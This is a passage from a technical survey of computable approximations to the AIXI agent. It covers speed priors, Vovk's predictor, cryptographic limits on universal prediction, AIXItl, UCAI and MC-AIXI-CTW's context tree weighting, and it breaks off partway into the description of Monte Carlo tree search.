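If some program p prints the first n symbols of the sequence in f(n) steps, where f is a polynomial, then S_Fast(x) is at least 2^(−2|p|) / f(n), and FAST needs only about 2|p| + log₂ f(n) + log₂(1/ε) phases, which take polynomial time. A prediction also requires the probability of the wrong next symbol. A program for the wrong continuation can run p until it has printed n symbols and then print the other bit. Specifying n takes about 2 log₂ n extra bits, which lowers the bound on S_Fast by a factor of about n⁴, so the time remains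 polynomial. For S_Kt, the same reasoning gives a number of phases polynomial in n, so the running time is exponential in that polynomial.

This is consistent with the diagonal argument because the degree of the polynomial depends on the sequence, and no single polynomial bounds the running time for all strings. The method is still far from practical, since its running time contains the factor 2^(2|p|), which is again about 10^60 if the shortest fast program for the data has 100 bits.

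### Vovk's fixed budget

A predictor can run in polynomial time if its designer limits in advance which sources it has to learn. Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, studied sources generated by sufficiently simple mechanisms. As Filan and colleagues describe his result, a measure ν is (α, γ)-simple for given functions α and γ if a universal machine can compute ν(x) in at most γ(|x|) steps while reading only α(|x|) bits of a possibly infinite program. If α is logarithmic, γ is polynomial and both are computable in polynomial time, then there is a polynomial-time measure that predicts sequences from every (α, γ)-simple source.

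Because of the logarithmic limit, there are only n^c candidate strings of c · log₂ n bits, and a program can try all of them in polynomial time. The diagonal argument still applies, but the sequence that defeats Vovk's predictor takes more time or program bits than α and γ allow. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) contains a similar result for strategies that bet on the next symbol, which correspond to predictors. For any polynomial time limit t(n), a single strategy that runs in time t(n) · n · log n wins at least a constant fraction of what each strategy within the limit wins. If the limit is n² steps, this single strategy needs about n³ log n.

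Filan and colleagues object that Vovk's method requires an arbitrary choice of time budget. A predictor with a budget of n² steps has no guarantee for a source that needs n³, while S_Kt has a guarantee for every polynomial-time source. They are right that S_Kt covers a wider range of sources, but the upper bound on its running time is doubly exponential. A designer who knows roughly how much computation time the source needs has good reason to prefer a fixed budget.

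### Results since 2016

Filan and colleagues left open whether S_Fast can learn stochastic sources, whether better loss bounds are possible, and how to narrow the wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on running time. Later work is relevant to these questions but does not settle them.

In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) look for a faster way to compute a simplified version of S_Fast. For a string of length n, they consider only programs of exactly n bits and stop after n² phases. They give a running time of O(n⁴ · 2^n) on an ordinary computer and O(n⁴ · 2^(n/2)) on a quantum computer, and they conjecture that the problem is as hard as #P, a class of counting problems.

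The simplification gives all programs of n bits the same weight, so it loses the prior's preference for short programs. Catt and Hutter say that they cannot guarantee convergence to the full speed prior. They also calculate running times by assuming that a program gets about i steps in phase i, but under the rules of FAST it gets 2^(i−n). For n = 10, that is 2^90 steps in the last phase (i = 100) instead of about 100.

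Cryptography provides evidence that predicting efficiently generated data is hard even on average. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of its outputs. Most modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, pseudorandom generators also exist, which expand a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips.

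For a fixed seed, a short, fast program computes the output of a pseudorandom generator. Both speed priors therefore learn to predict that output after a number of errors roughly proportional to the length of the seed. An algorithm that approximated either prior in polynomial time on most of these outputs would break the generator. The diagonal argument shows only that every fast approximation fails on some strings, but if one-way functions exist, fast approximations also fail on typical outputs of the generator.

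*The program is still there* (2026) proves a related result about finding the programs themselves. It considers strings of N = ℓ² bits that a generator produces from ℓ-bit seeds, so each string has a fast program of about √N bits. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For example, a million-bit string of this kind has a fast program of roughly a thousand bits, but an efficient search is unlikely to find even one of half a million bits. If P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a polynomial-time algorithm could find the shortest fast program.

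An older theorem by Impagliazzo and Levin, from 1990, concerns universal extrapolation, a weaker goal than universal prediction. Given data that an efficient program generated from random bits, the task is to produce random bits that could have led to the data, with nearly the correct probabilities. Running the program on these bits then yields plausible continuations. Each data source may have its own extrapolator, which avoids the diagonal argument. As *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the theorem, this task is feasible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) shows that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when it is mildly hard to compute, for a random string, the length of the shortest program that prints it within a polynomial time limit.

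These results are compatible with Vovk's polynomial-time predictor because they concern a larger class of sources. Vovk requires that a program can quickly compute the probability of a string, and the theorem about S_Kt requires that a program can quickly estimate it. The cryptographic results require only that a program can generate the data quickly. A pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed meets this weaker condition. But computing the probability of an output would reveal whether any seed produces it, which the generator is designed to hide.

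## An agent with a computable prior: what it gains and what it loses

If AIXI is allowed to choose slightly suboptimal actions, its prior is the only part of its definition that no program can compute. Replacing that prior, the universal mixture ξ, with a speed prior therefore gives an agent that a program could run, given enough time. But the new agent has a weaker learning guarantee and is biased toward futures that take little computation.

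### When near-optimal actions are computable

Let ρ(percepts ‖ actions) be a mixture over environments that gives every history positive probability, and suppose a program can compute ρ to any accuracy. Suppose also that a program can compute the discount function and its remaining totals Γₜ, as it can for geometric discounting. Then for every ε > 0 there is a computable ε-optimal policy for ρ.

The proof starts from the probability of the next percept e after the history h and the action a, which is ρ(hae) / ρ(h). A program can compute this ratio to any accuracy because ρ(h) is positive. If ρ(h) could be zero, the program might have to divide by a number that it cannot distinguish from zero. With these probabilities, the agent can plan like AIMU, using a finite calculation up to the effective horizon.

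Leike's corollary about AIMU requires a computable measure, so it does not cover speed priors, which are only semimeasures. However, it is easy to extend. The proof requires a measure only to show that the probabilities are computable, which is already assumed here. Cutting off the plan also works for a semimeasure, because lost probability can only make late rewards count for less.

Exactly optimal policies are still only limit computable because of ties, and some computable environments have no computable optimal policy. In an example that is not from the thesis, the agent sees n ones and then a zero, after which it chooses between "left" and "right". Each action leads to a reward of 1 with probability ½, but if program number n, given n as its input, names one of the actions after k steps, the probability for the other action is higher by 2^(−k−1). This environment is computable because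 running program n for k steps determines both probabilities to within 2^(−k−1). For any computable policy, some program computes, for each n, which action the policy takes after n ones and a zero. When n is that program's number, the environment makes the other action better, so the policy is not optimal.

### A speed prior that responds to actions

Leike's thesis extends S_Kt from strings to environments and credits the idea to work by Filan from 2015:

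S_Kt(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p), summed over all programs p that print the percepts when given the actions.

Each program p reads the actions from a separate input tape, and t(p) is the number of steps p takes from the start of the history until it prints the last percept.

Leike and Hutter's framework forbids percepts from depending on later actions, but the formula alone does not prevent this. Suppose a program reads two actions before it prints its first percept. Given only the first action, it gets stuck and adds nothing to the probability of any first percept. Given both actions, it adds to the probability of the first two percepts together. A history could then be more probable than its beginning, which is impossible for a semimeasure. If the machine instead supplied all actions in advance, the first percept could depend on the second action, and the agent would appear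 able to change its past.

One way to avoid both problems is to release the action for cycle k + 1 only after the program has printed the percept for cycle k. A program that tries to read an action too early waits forever and contributes nothing further. Under this rule, the percepts up to cycle k, and the number of steps it takes to print them, depend only on the first k actions.

The interactive S_Kt meets the conditions of the theorem. It is positive for every history, because some program stores the percepts as a list and prints them whatever the agent does. It is computable, because programs that need more than T steps together contribute less than 1/T, so an algorithm can run every program for T steps and ignore the rest. With geometric discounting, an agent that plans with S_Kt has a computable ε-optimal policy.

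### Why the agent prefers cheap futures

A program's contribution to S_Kt shrinks as the program runs, even if it keeps producing percepts. Suppose only one program matters and it has used 100 steps so far. If the next percept appears after 200 steps in total, the program's contribution falls from 2^(−|p|)/100 to 2^(−|p|)/200. The agent therefore gives this percept a probability of 0.5, although the program is certain to print it.

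This affects the agent's choices. In the table, only the next reward counts, and the program takes longer to compute the result of "left" than of "right".

| Action | Total steps | Reward | Probability of the percept | Value | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 200 | 1 | 100/200 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right | 101 | 0.6 | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.6 |

The agent goes right and gives up 40% of the reward it could have had, because the smaller reward takes less time to compute.

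These factors multiply over several cycles. If the program has taken T steps so far and will have taken T′ steps when a later reward arrives, the agent multiplies that reward by T/T′, on top of the ordinary discount. For a program that takes the same number of steps in every cycle, a reward 90 cycles ahead counts for a tenth of its normal weight in cycle 10 and for 99% of it in cycle 10,000. A young agent is therefore short-sighted, and the effect fades with age as long as each cycle takes about the same amount of computation. But even an old agent halves the value of a reward if computing it takes as many steps as the whole history did, as it might if the reward depends on the result of a long search by a chess program.

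Lost probability is even more harmful under the iterative definition of value. The total probability that S_Kt assigns to all histories of length m tends to zero as m grows, so every policy has an iterative value of exactly 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing between actions.

Normalising the percept probabilities after each action, as Solomonoff did for M, solves this problem. The normalised prior is a computable measure, so Leike's corollary for AIMU applies to it directly. It also keeps its learning guarantees, as M does. In the example, both percepts become certain, and the agent goes left.

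Leike describes a similar distortion in an entropy-seeking agent, which chooses actions whose results it expects to be surprising. In his example, two environments are equally likely. The first action produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The second action produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments. If an action produces no percept, the environment ends. Only the first action can reveal which environment is real, but the agent rates it at 0.432 bits and the second at 0.5 bits, because it counts uncertainty about whether the environment will end as information. After normalisation, the first action is rated at 1 bit and the second at 0 bits.

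Normalisation corrects comparisons between actions but not between different results of the same action. Suppose two programs of equal length have each used 100 steps. After "left", one needs another 100 steps to output a reward of 1, and the other needs one more step to output a reward of 0. The normalised probability of the reward of 1 is about 0.34. An agent that gave the two programs equal weight would prefer "left" to a certain reward of 0.4, but the agent with the normalised prior chooses the certain reward.

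Normalisation also removes the property that motivated speed priors. Schmidhuber's postulate requires the total probability of all strings of length n to tend to zero as n grows. Under a measure this total is always 1, so no measure can satisfy the postulate. An agent is probably better off without this property, since the postulate made the agent give up the larger reward.

### Weaker guarantees of learning

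The mixture ξ dominates the true environment μ with a fixed constant, but for S_Kt the constant becomes a fraction that shrinks as the history gets longer. If a program can estimate μ in polynomial time, then

S_Kt(percepts ‖ actions) ≥ c · μ(percepts ‖ actions) / g(t),

where c is a positive constant and g is a polynomial in the number of cycles t. Filan and colleagues point out that g need not depend on the probability of the data. A program that runs in polynomial time has no time to print a number with more than polynomially many digits, so it cannot output an extremely small positive probability. For environments that take longer to estimate, S_Kt has no such bound.

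Suppose an environment outputs one bit per cycle, and a 100-bit program generates the first t cycles in t³ steps. By the loss bound for S_Kt, the expected squared error of the prediction exceeds 0.01 in at most about 5,600 of the first million cycles and about 6,600 of the first billion. With ξ and a 100-bit description, the limit is 3,500 cycles in total. Under S_Kt, the share of cycles in which the bound allows such errors still tends to zero.

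An agent mainly needs to predict the results of its own behaviour correctly. With probability 1, the value that AIXI's mixture assigns to the agent's policy converges to the policy's true value. For S_Kt, Leike proves only that the difference between the assigned and true values, averaged over all cycles so far, converges to zero. Leike's result holds for every policy, however hard it is to compute, because the prior takes actions as inputs and does not have to predict them.

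An agent's average error can converge to zero even if it is badly wrong in cycles 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, since it would make only seven such mistakes in the first million cycles. But in an environment with traps, a single late mistake may lose all future reward. Nobody has shown that an agent using S_Kt makes mistakes like these.

Leike's result also requires a bounded effective horizon, because S_Kt learns to forecast only a fixed number of cycles ahead. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the discount function γ(t) = 1/t² does not, since its horizon grows with the agent's age. AIXI's guarantee holds for both discount functions. Neither guarantee implies that the agent acts well, because an agent can learn the exact value of its own policy without ever discovering that another policy has a higher value.

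### Environments that simulate the agent

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses an adversarial environment that rewards the agent only after it deviates from its own policy. Such an environment exists for every computable agent, whatever its prior. The agent never deviates, so it receives 0 reward forever, although any other action in the first cycle would have earned the maximum reward from then on.

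Under ξ, deviating would eventually look better to the agent. Under S_Kt, the weight of the hostile environment falls too quickly for this to happen. If the environment has taken 2^(2^10) steps by cycle 10, it contributes less than 2^(−1024) to the prior, while a short, fast program that always prints zeros reproduces the history exactly. The agent therefore predicts its rewards correctly but never earns any.

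This does not contradict Leike's result, which covers only environments that a program can estimate in polynomial time. An environment that directly simulates the agent takes at least as long to run as the agent does. Even if a faster simulation existed, the result would guarantee only that the agent learns the value of its own policy, which it correctly estimates as 0.

For pure prediction, the loss bound for S_Kt rules out simulating it in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues observe that M and the speed priors each learn a certain class of sequences and therefore cannot belong to that class themselves. Their argument does not extend to agents in general, because a predictor sees the correct answer after every mistake, while an agent may never see what reward another action would have earned.

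A fast agent is easier to defeat than a slow one because it takes less computation to simulate. If an agent needs t³ steps to choose its action in cycle t, an environment needs only about t⁴/4 steps to simulate it for t cycles. An opponent with a copy of the agent's program and somewhat more computing time could do this. An agent that uses S_Kt is protected against such opponents only because its decisions take so long.

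### The cost of one action

The methods that Filan and colleagues use for strings also give an estimate for an agent, which is not in their paper. Let S(h) be the prior probability of the history so far. Programs that need more than T steps contribute less than 1/T to S_Kt in total, even when added up over all possible futures of the same length. An agent that ignores these programs therefore underestimates the value of an action by less than 1/(T · S(h)). To keep the loss per choice below δ, it must run all programs for

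T = 1/(δ · S(h)) steps.

The programs the agent has already run give a lower bound on S(h), so it can tell when T is large enough without knowing S(h) exactly. A program can read at most T bits in T steps, so the agent may have to run as many as 2^T programs.

Consider again an agent with 2 actions, 4 possible percepts, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted total loss of 0.1. If it plans 25 cycles ahead, it loses at most 0.9^25, or about 0.072, by cutting off the plan there. Losses from single choices can total up to ten times the loss per choice, so δ = 0.002 keeps the total loss below 0.1. Before the first percept, S(h) is 1 and T is 500, so there are already up to 2^500, or about 10^150, programs.

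Suppose a 20-bit program that takes 20 steps per cycle explains the history after 100 cycles. It has run for 2,000 steps, so S(h) is at least 2^(−20)/2,000 and T may be as large as 10^12. The number of programs then has about 300 billion digits. If the percepts are random, the amount of computation grows even faster, because each additional random bit roughly doubles T, which squares the number of programs.

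With Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast, decisions take much less computation. If an interactive version uses the same phases as the FAST algorithm, the agent can stop after phase k once 2^(−k) is at most δ · S(h). In the table, the agent repeats the calculation for each of the 2^25 possible sequences of future actions, on a computer that takes a billion steps per second.

| Decision | Agent with S_Kt | Agent with S_Fast |
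|---|---|---|
| Before the first percept | up to 10^150 programs | 9 phases, about 5 minutes |
| After 100 cycles, with the 20-bit program | up to 2^(10^12) programs | 59 phases, about 70 billion years |

S_Fast takes less computation but has a weaker guarantee, since nobody has proved that it can learn random environments. Filan and colleagues also suggest a more general prior, a mixture over some class of measures that reduces each measure's weight according to its computation time. Their loss bounds still hold if all the measures in the class are computable in polynomial time, but how much computation such a mixture would take is an open question.

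## AIXItl: limiting the length and running time of programs

A speed prior makes AIXI computable by reducing the weight of slow environments. Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, keeps the universal mixture ξ and instead limits the policies the agent can choose. He described it in 2000, in the report that introduced AIXI. In the name, t is the maximum computation time per cycle and l is the maximum program length. AIXItl first searches for proofs about how much reward short programs can earn, then in each cycle follows the program with the highest proven value.

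### Why limit policies instead of environments?

A more obvious approach is to restrict ξ to environments whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps. Hutter considered this mixture and rejected it. It is computable, but an agent that plans with it still has to go through every possible history up to its horizon, which takes about 2^l · t steps per history. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, the earlier agent with 2 actions, 4 possible percepts and a plan of 22 cycles needs about 8 · 10^28 steps per decision, or more than 2 trillion years on a computer that takes a billion steps per second.

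Hutter's main objection is that the agent achieves little for the amount of computation it uses. It should do at least as well as agents that plan by brute force in a single environment, but a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly. Useful programs take shortcuts and reuse earlier calculations, so Hutter compares arbitrary programs that map histories to actions, however they work internally.

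### Programs that estimate their own value

To choose between such programs, the agent needs their values in ξ, which no program can compute. Hutter therefore requires each candidate program p to output both an action and a number w, an estimate of its own value, in every cycle. Let N(p, h) be the expected total reward that p earns in ξ after the history h, up to a fixed horizon, multiplied by ξ(h). Multiplying by ξ(h) doesn't change the ranking of programs, and it makes N possible to approximate from below. Hutter calls p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if w ≤ N(p, h) after every history h, including histories in which other programs chose the earlier actions.

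A program can justify a claimed value by examining finitely many environments, because no reward is negative and the remaining environments can only add to its value. Suppose p finds a 10-bit environment program that reproduces the history and gives p a total reward of 3. It can then safely claim 3 · 2^(−10) = 3/1,024. If another candidate finds a 9-bit environment program that reproduces the history and gives it a total reward of 2, it can claim 2 · 2^(−9) = 4/1,024. AIXItl ranks it above p, even though p's value might be higher when all environments are counted.

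With enough time, valid claims can come as close as desired to the best possible value. Hutter considers a sequence of programs p₁, p₂, …, where pᵢ spends i steps approximating ξ and looking for a good plan. If pᵢ starts a new search in every cycle, its claim may be too high, because the history grows and i steps may no longer be enough to find the same plan in the next cycle. Hutter's description doesn't address this problem, but pᵢ can avoid it by storing its plan and replacing it only with one that has a higher lower bound.

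### The algorithm and its cost

AIXItl works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of l_P bits and check whether each is a proof of VA(p) for some program p in a fixed formal system. Keep the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most t steps. If a program does not finish in time, set its claim to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
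4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3. The programs keep their stored results from earlier cycles.

Steps 1 and 2 happen only once and take about l_P² · 2^(l_P) computation steps. After that, each cycle takes about 2^l · t computation steps. The table is calculated with t = 1,000 and a billion computation steps per second, ignoring constant factors.

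| Maximum length l | Steps per cycle | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10^6 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 bits | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 10^33 | 4 · 10^16 years |

The computation time per cycle does not depend on the number of actions or the planning horizon, because any planning happens inside the candidate programs. The setup is a greater obstacle because a proof of VA(p) has to contain p, so l_P is normally much larger than l. Even with l_P = 100, which is too short for any realistic proof, the setup would take about 4 · 10^17 years. *Goedel Machines* describes a related design that searches for proofs about its own future performance while it is running.

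### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Hutter calls one program effectively at least as intelligent as another if its claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. His theorem states that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as every program that

- has at most l bits,
- takes at most t steps per cycle, and
- has a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits.

The proof is immediate, since AIXItl adopts the highest claim among all the candidates.

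The theorem compares claims, which is weaker than comparing rewards. AIXItl can earn less than the claim it adopts, because it may switch to another program in the next cycle. In an example with only one environment, going right in the first cycle gives a reward of 0.5 and nothing afterwards. Going left gives nothing at first, but in the second cycle "open" gives 0.9 and "leave" gives 0.2.

| | First cycle | Second cycle, after "left" |
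|---|---|---|
| Program A | "left", claim 0.9 | "open", claim 0.1 |
| Program B | "right", claim 0.5 | "leave", claim 0.2 |
| AIXItl | "left" | "leave" |

Both programs are valid, since neither ever claims more than it would earn. A's second claim is far too low, which the definition of validity allows. AIXItl follows A and then B and earns 0.2, whereas A alone would have earned 0.9 and B alone 0.5. By the theorem, AIXItl is still effectively at least as intelligent as both. Hutter mentions a related problem, that a program may lead the agent into situations that only this program can handle. He expects this to do little harm when the agent's life consists of separate episodes, such as games of chess.

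The time limit causes another problem, which Hutter doesn't list among AIXItl's limitations. The proof of VA(p) is about p running without a time limit, but step 3 may stop p before it finishes. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.5 now or accept a bet that gives a reward of 1 if it factors a large number in the next cycle. A program that accepts the bet and then tries every possible divisor is certain to find the factors if it isn't stopped, so it can validly claim a reward of 1. AIXItl therefore accepts the bet, but it stops the program after t steps and earns nothing unless another candidate finds the factors in time.

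A stricter condition on claims solves both problems, although it is not part of Hutter's construction. The proofs must concern programs with the time limit already included, and must show that

w(h) ≤ Σₑ [r · ξ(hae) + w(hae)] for every history h,

where a is the program's action, r is the reward in the percept e, and claims after the last cycle are 0. The next reward and the program's own next claims must therefore cover its current claim. Program A fails this test, because 0.9 is more than 0 + 0.1. If every candidate passes, switching to a higher claim never does harm. Working backwards from the last cycle then shows that AIXItl's true value is at least as high as the claim it adopts.

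### Good policies without short proofs

AIXItl may ignore an excellent program because its proof is too long. For example, suppose a game shows a large number in every cycle and gives a reward of 1 for correctly answering "prime" or "composite". Nine in ten numbers are composite. The limits are t = 10,000 steps and l_P = 5,000 bits. The figures in the table are invented.

| Program | Steps per cycle | Shortest proof of its claims | Average reward if it runs alone | Result in AIXItl |
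|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every divisor | 10^9 | 3,000 bits | 1 | stopped, claim set to 0 |
| Uses a fast primality test | 8,000 | 20,000 bits | 1 | never becomes a candidate |
| Always answers "composite" | 100 | 2,000 bits | 0.9 | chosen |

The fast test always gives the right answer within the time limit, but the proof of this is too long. A version that always reports a value of 0 would have a short proof, but it would lose to the program that always answers "composite". Raising l_P to 20,000 would admit the fast test, but it would also make the setup take more than 2^15,000 times as long. Hutter doubts that sophisticated programs can produce good actions without any form of justification, but he concedes that it may not be convertible into an estimate of value.

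Leike constructs a universal machine U′ on which no program has a proof of any length. The formal system is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In cycle k, U′ first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in these axioms. If it finds one, it outputs a claimed value of 2, although values on Leike's scale cannot exceed 1. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary universal machine U.

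If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always behave identically. But proving VA(p) for any program p on U′ would also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So AIXItl has no candidates on U′, whatever its limits.

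A stronger formal system could prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Leike notes that the same construction works against any system that cannot prove its own consistency. The machine U′ is artificial, and a designer could choose another one. For a fixed lifetime of m cycles, proofs exist even on U′, because Peano arithmetic can verify that m steps of the search find nothing.

### Does AIXItl approach AIXI?

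Hutter (2000) states in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as t and l grow. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he expects this only "in some sense".

Suppose the formal system can prove each program pᵢ valid. Then for any given history h and any δ > 0, one of these programs is a candidate with a claim within δ of the best possible value, provided t, l and l_P are large enough. The highest claim among the candidates is at least as high, and it cannot exceed the value of the chosen action followed by perfect play. AIXItl's action therefore loses at most δ compared with the best action. If two actions are tied for best, AIXItl may keep switching between them as its limits grow.

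The length and time limits AIXItl needs depend on the history, so with fixed limits it may choose worse actions in later cycles. Over a fixed lifetime only finitely many histories are possible, so large enough limits make the total loss as small as desired. On Leike's machine U′, when claims cover an unlimited number of cycles, AIXItl never has any candidates and so never approaches AIXI.

Leike calls AIXItl needlessly complicated. Leike and Hutter showed that an anytime algorithm exists for ε-optimal AIXI, and stopping it after a fixed time gives a computable agent that approaches AIXI without needing proofs. This agent is the better theoretical approximation, but it is a brute-force planner of the kind Hutter wanted to avoid. AIXItl, by contrast, can use a fast, specialised program as soon as it has a proof for it. Hutter adds that a proof can establish a high value without running the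 slow environment programs on which that value depends. However, these advantages require a setup phase that no real computer could complete.

### Programs that always terminate

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) proposes an agent called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI). It replaces ξ with a mixture over environments written in a language whose programs always terminate. Typed lambda calculi, a family of simple formal programming languages, have this property because their rules exclude endless loops. Every environment therefore produces its next percept after finitely many steps, and UCAI needs no limit on program length or running time.

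UCAI computes a value over infinitely many programs by going through them from shortest to longest. Because every program terminates, it can determine whether each one reproduces the history. As in Gács's proof about measures, the weights add up to 1, so once the agent has examined programs with a total weight of 1 − δ, the rest can change the result by at most δ. Since no environment stops producing percepts, UCAI's mixture is a measure, and the recursive and iterative definitions of value agree.

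Suppose that all programs longer than n bits have a total weight of 0.9ⁿ. If the history has probability 2^(−20) and the agent must estimate each action's value to within 1/128, the remaining weight must fall below 2^(−27). This first happens at n = 178, and there are about 7 · 10^44 programs of at most that length.

Katayama's algorithm prints each value as an endless stream of binary digits and never changes a digit it has printed. Ordinary binary digits don't allow this. If a value is very close to ½, for example, the first digit could remain undecided forever. Katayama therefore also allows the digit −1. A first digit of 1 is then compatible with any value between 0 and 1, because later digits can subtract from it.

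Exact ties remain a problem, and Katayama removes them by making tiny random changes to the prior. UCAI shrinks each program's weight by a random fraction of at most 2^(−64), read from an endless stream of random bits. For every action b, the language contains an environment that reproduces the history and then gives the highest reward forever if the agent chooses b, and the lowest otherwise. The random part of this environment's weight affects the value of b differently from the values of the other actions. So with probability 1, no two actions are exactly tied and UCAI finds the best one in finite time.

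One step of Katayama's proof is wrong as written, but the theorem still holds. The step moves the choice of later actions in front of the sum over percepts, as if the agent had to fix all its actions in advance. In the earlier example with environments A and B and two rewards, this would lower the best possible value from 0.75 to 0.5, because the agent could not react to the first reward. Choosing between complete policies instead of fixed sequences of actions corrects the step. The special environment for b ignores all later actions, so the argument about its random weight still works.

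Removing ties in this way takes a lot of computation, because two previously tied actions now differ by at most 2^(−64) on Katayama's scale, and the remaining weight must be smaller than that difference. With the weights assumed above, UCAI would have to examine about 10^107 programs. An agent that accepts a small loss can stop much earlier.

### Is UCAI more powerful than AIXItl?

AIXItl limits the length and running time of policies. Katayama describes it as limiting the length and running time of environment programs, but that description fits the agent that Hutter rejected.

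| | Hutter's rejected agent | AIXItl | UCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | environments with at most l bits and t steps | policies with at most l bits, t steps and a short proof | environments that always terminate |
| Prior | a finite mixture | the full mixture ξ | an infinite, computable mixture |
| Steps per cycle | about 2^l · t for every possible history | about 2^l · t, after the setup | finite, but without a fixed limit |

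The claim in Katayama's title holds for the rejected agent, because a terminating language can express any program with a fixed time limit, and UCAI also includes programs of every length. AIXItl, however, evaluates its policies using ξ, which contains every computable environment. UCAI's mixture omits at least one of these environments, since it is a computable measure and so fails to learn at least one computable sequence.

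Katayama defends the smaller class by arguing that an environment only has to finish its computation for the current cycle. It can still simulate any Turing machine by carrying out one step per cycle and storing the tape between cycles. The excluded environments need more time within a single cycle than any program in the language can take. Excluding them is a small loss in practice if the language is sufficiently expressive, but UCAI therefore lacks AIXI's guarantee for all computable environments.

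Katayama also argues that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl when both agents face a deadline. UCAI can skip long programs once short ones have determined which action is best, and if time runs out, it can choose using the digits it has computed so far. The amount of work saved by skipping programs is unpredictable, and no theorem compares the interrupted agent with other programs of similar length and speed. Katayama acknowledges that UCAI must simulate the environment many times each cycle. UCAI also plans by going through possible histories, and Hutter turned from environments to policies to avoid doing that.

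## Approximations that have been run: MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors

None of the computable agents described so far is practical. Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver developed MC-AIXI-CTW between 2009 and 2011. It was the first approximation of AIXI to learn games on an ordinary workstation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2010) divides AIXI into learning and planning and replaces each with a fast algorithm. For learning, it replaces the universal mixture ξ with context tree weighting (CTW), which computes an exact mixture over a much smaller class of models. For planning, it replaces the search through all possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of them.

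### Context tree weighting

CTW is a prediction and compression algorithm that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, one tree with three leaves uses only the latest bit if that bit is a 1, and the latest two bits if it is a 0. Each leaf stands for one context and has its own probability that the next bit is a 1. No tree uses more than the last D bits.

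CTW learns the probability at each leaf with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. If a context has so far been followed by a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability of another 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

The estimate starts at ½ and rises to 7/8 after three ones in a row. Multiplying the successive estimates gives KT(a, b), the probability of all the bits seen in that context.

The weight of a tree is 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the length of a code with one bit for every split and one bit for every leaf shallower than the maximum depth D. The three-leaf tree has a code of 3 bits if D = 2 and 5 bits if D = 3. Like AIXI's prior, this weighting favours simple models, but here simplicity means a small tree rather than a short program.

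There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5, and for D = 32 their number has about 760 million digits. CTW still computes their exact weighted sum, with a recursion over contexts:

P(n) = KT(n) if the context n has length D,

P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(0n) · P(1n) otherwise.

Here KT(n) is the KT probability of the bits that followed context n, and 0n and 1n extend n by one earlier bit. The first term covers the trees that stop at n, and the second covers those that split there. Multiplying out the products gives one term for every tree, with the correct weight, so the value for the empty context is the probability of the data under the mixture. A new bit changes the counts in only D + 1 contexts, so an update takes time proportional to D.

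For example, suppose D = 1, the first bit is 0 and serves only as context, and the next six bits are 101010.

| Context | Bits that followed it | KT probability |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5/1024 |
| latest bit was 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 = 5/16 |
| latest bit was 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 |

There are only two trees. The one without a split assigns the data a probability of 5/1024, and the one with a split assigns it 5/16 · 5/16 = 100/1024. The mixture's probability is 1/2 · 5/1024 + 1/2 · 100/1024 = 105/2048, and the tree with a split now has 20/21 of the posterior weight. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is 7/8 under the tree with a split and 1/2 under the other. The mixture therefore predicts a 1 with probability 20/21 · 7/8 + 1/21 · 1/2 = 6/7.

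To use CTW in an agent, Veness and colleagues encode actions and percepts as bits. Action bits are added to the context but not to the counts, so the model conditions on actions without predicting them. Each bit of the percept has its own context tree, which keeps the statistics for rewards separate from those for observations. In the largest experiment, a percept has 24 bits and D is 96, so learning from one percept updates about 2,600 contexts, regardless of how long the agent has been running.

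### Monte Carlo tree search

Near-optimal planning in the CTW mixture is computable, but a complete search is too slow. One test problem has 4 actions and 2 possible percepts per cycle, and the agent plans 12 cycles ahead. A complete search would cover 8^12 (about 69 billion) histories. MC-AIXI-CTW performs well on this problem with 500 simulated futures per decision.

Its search algorithm, ρUCT, extends UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006 and which others used in programs for the board game Go. ρUCT builds a tree of possible histories that starts from the current one. Each simulation has four phases:

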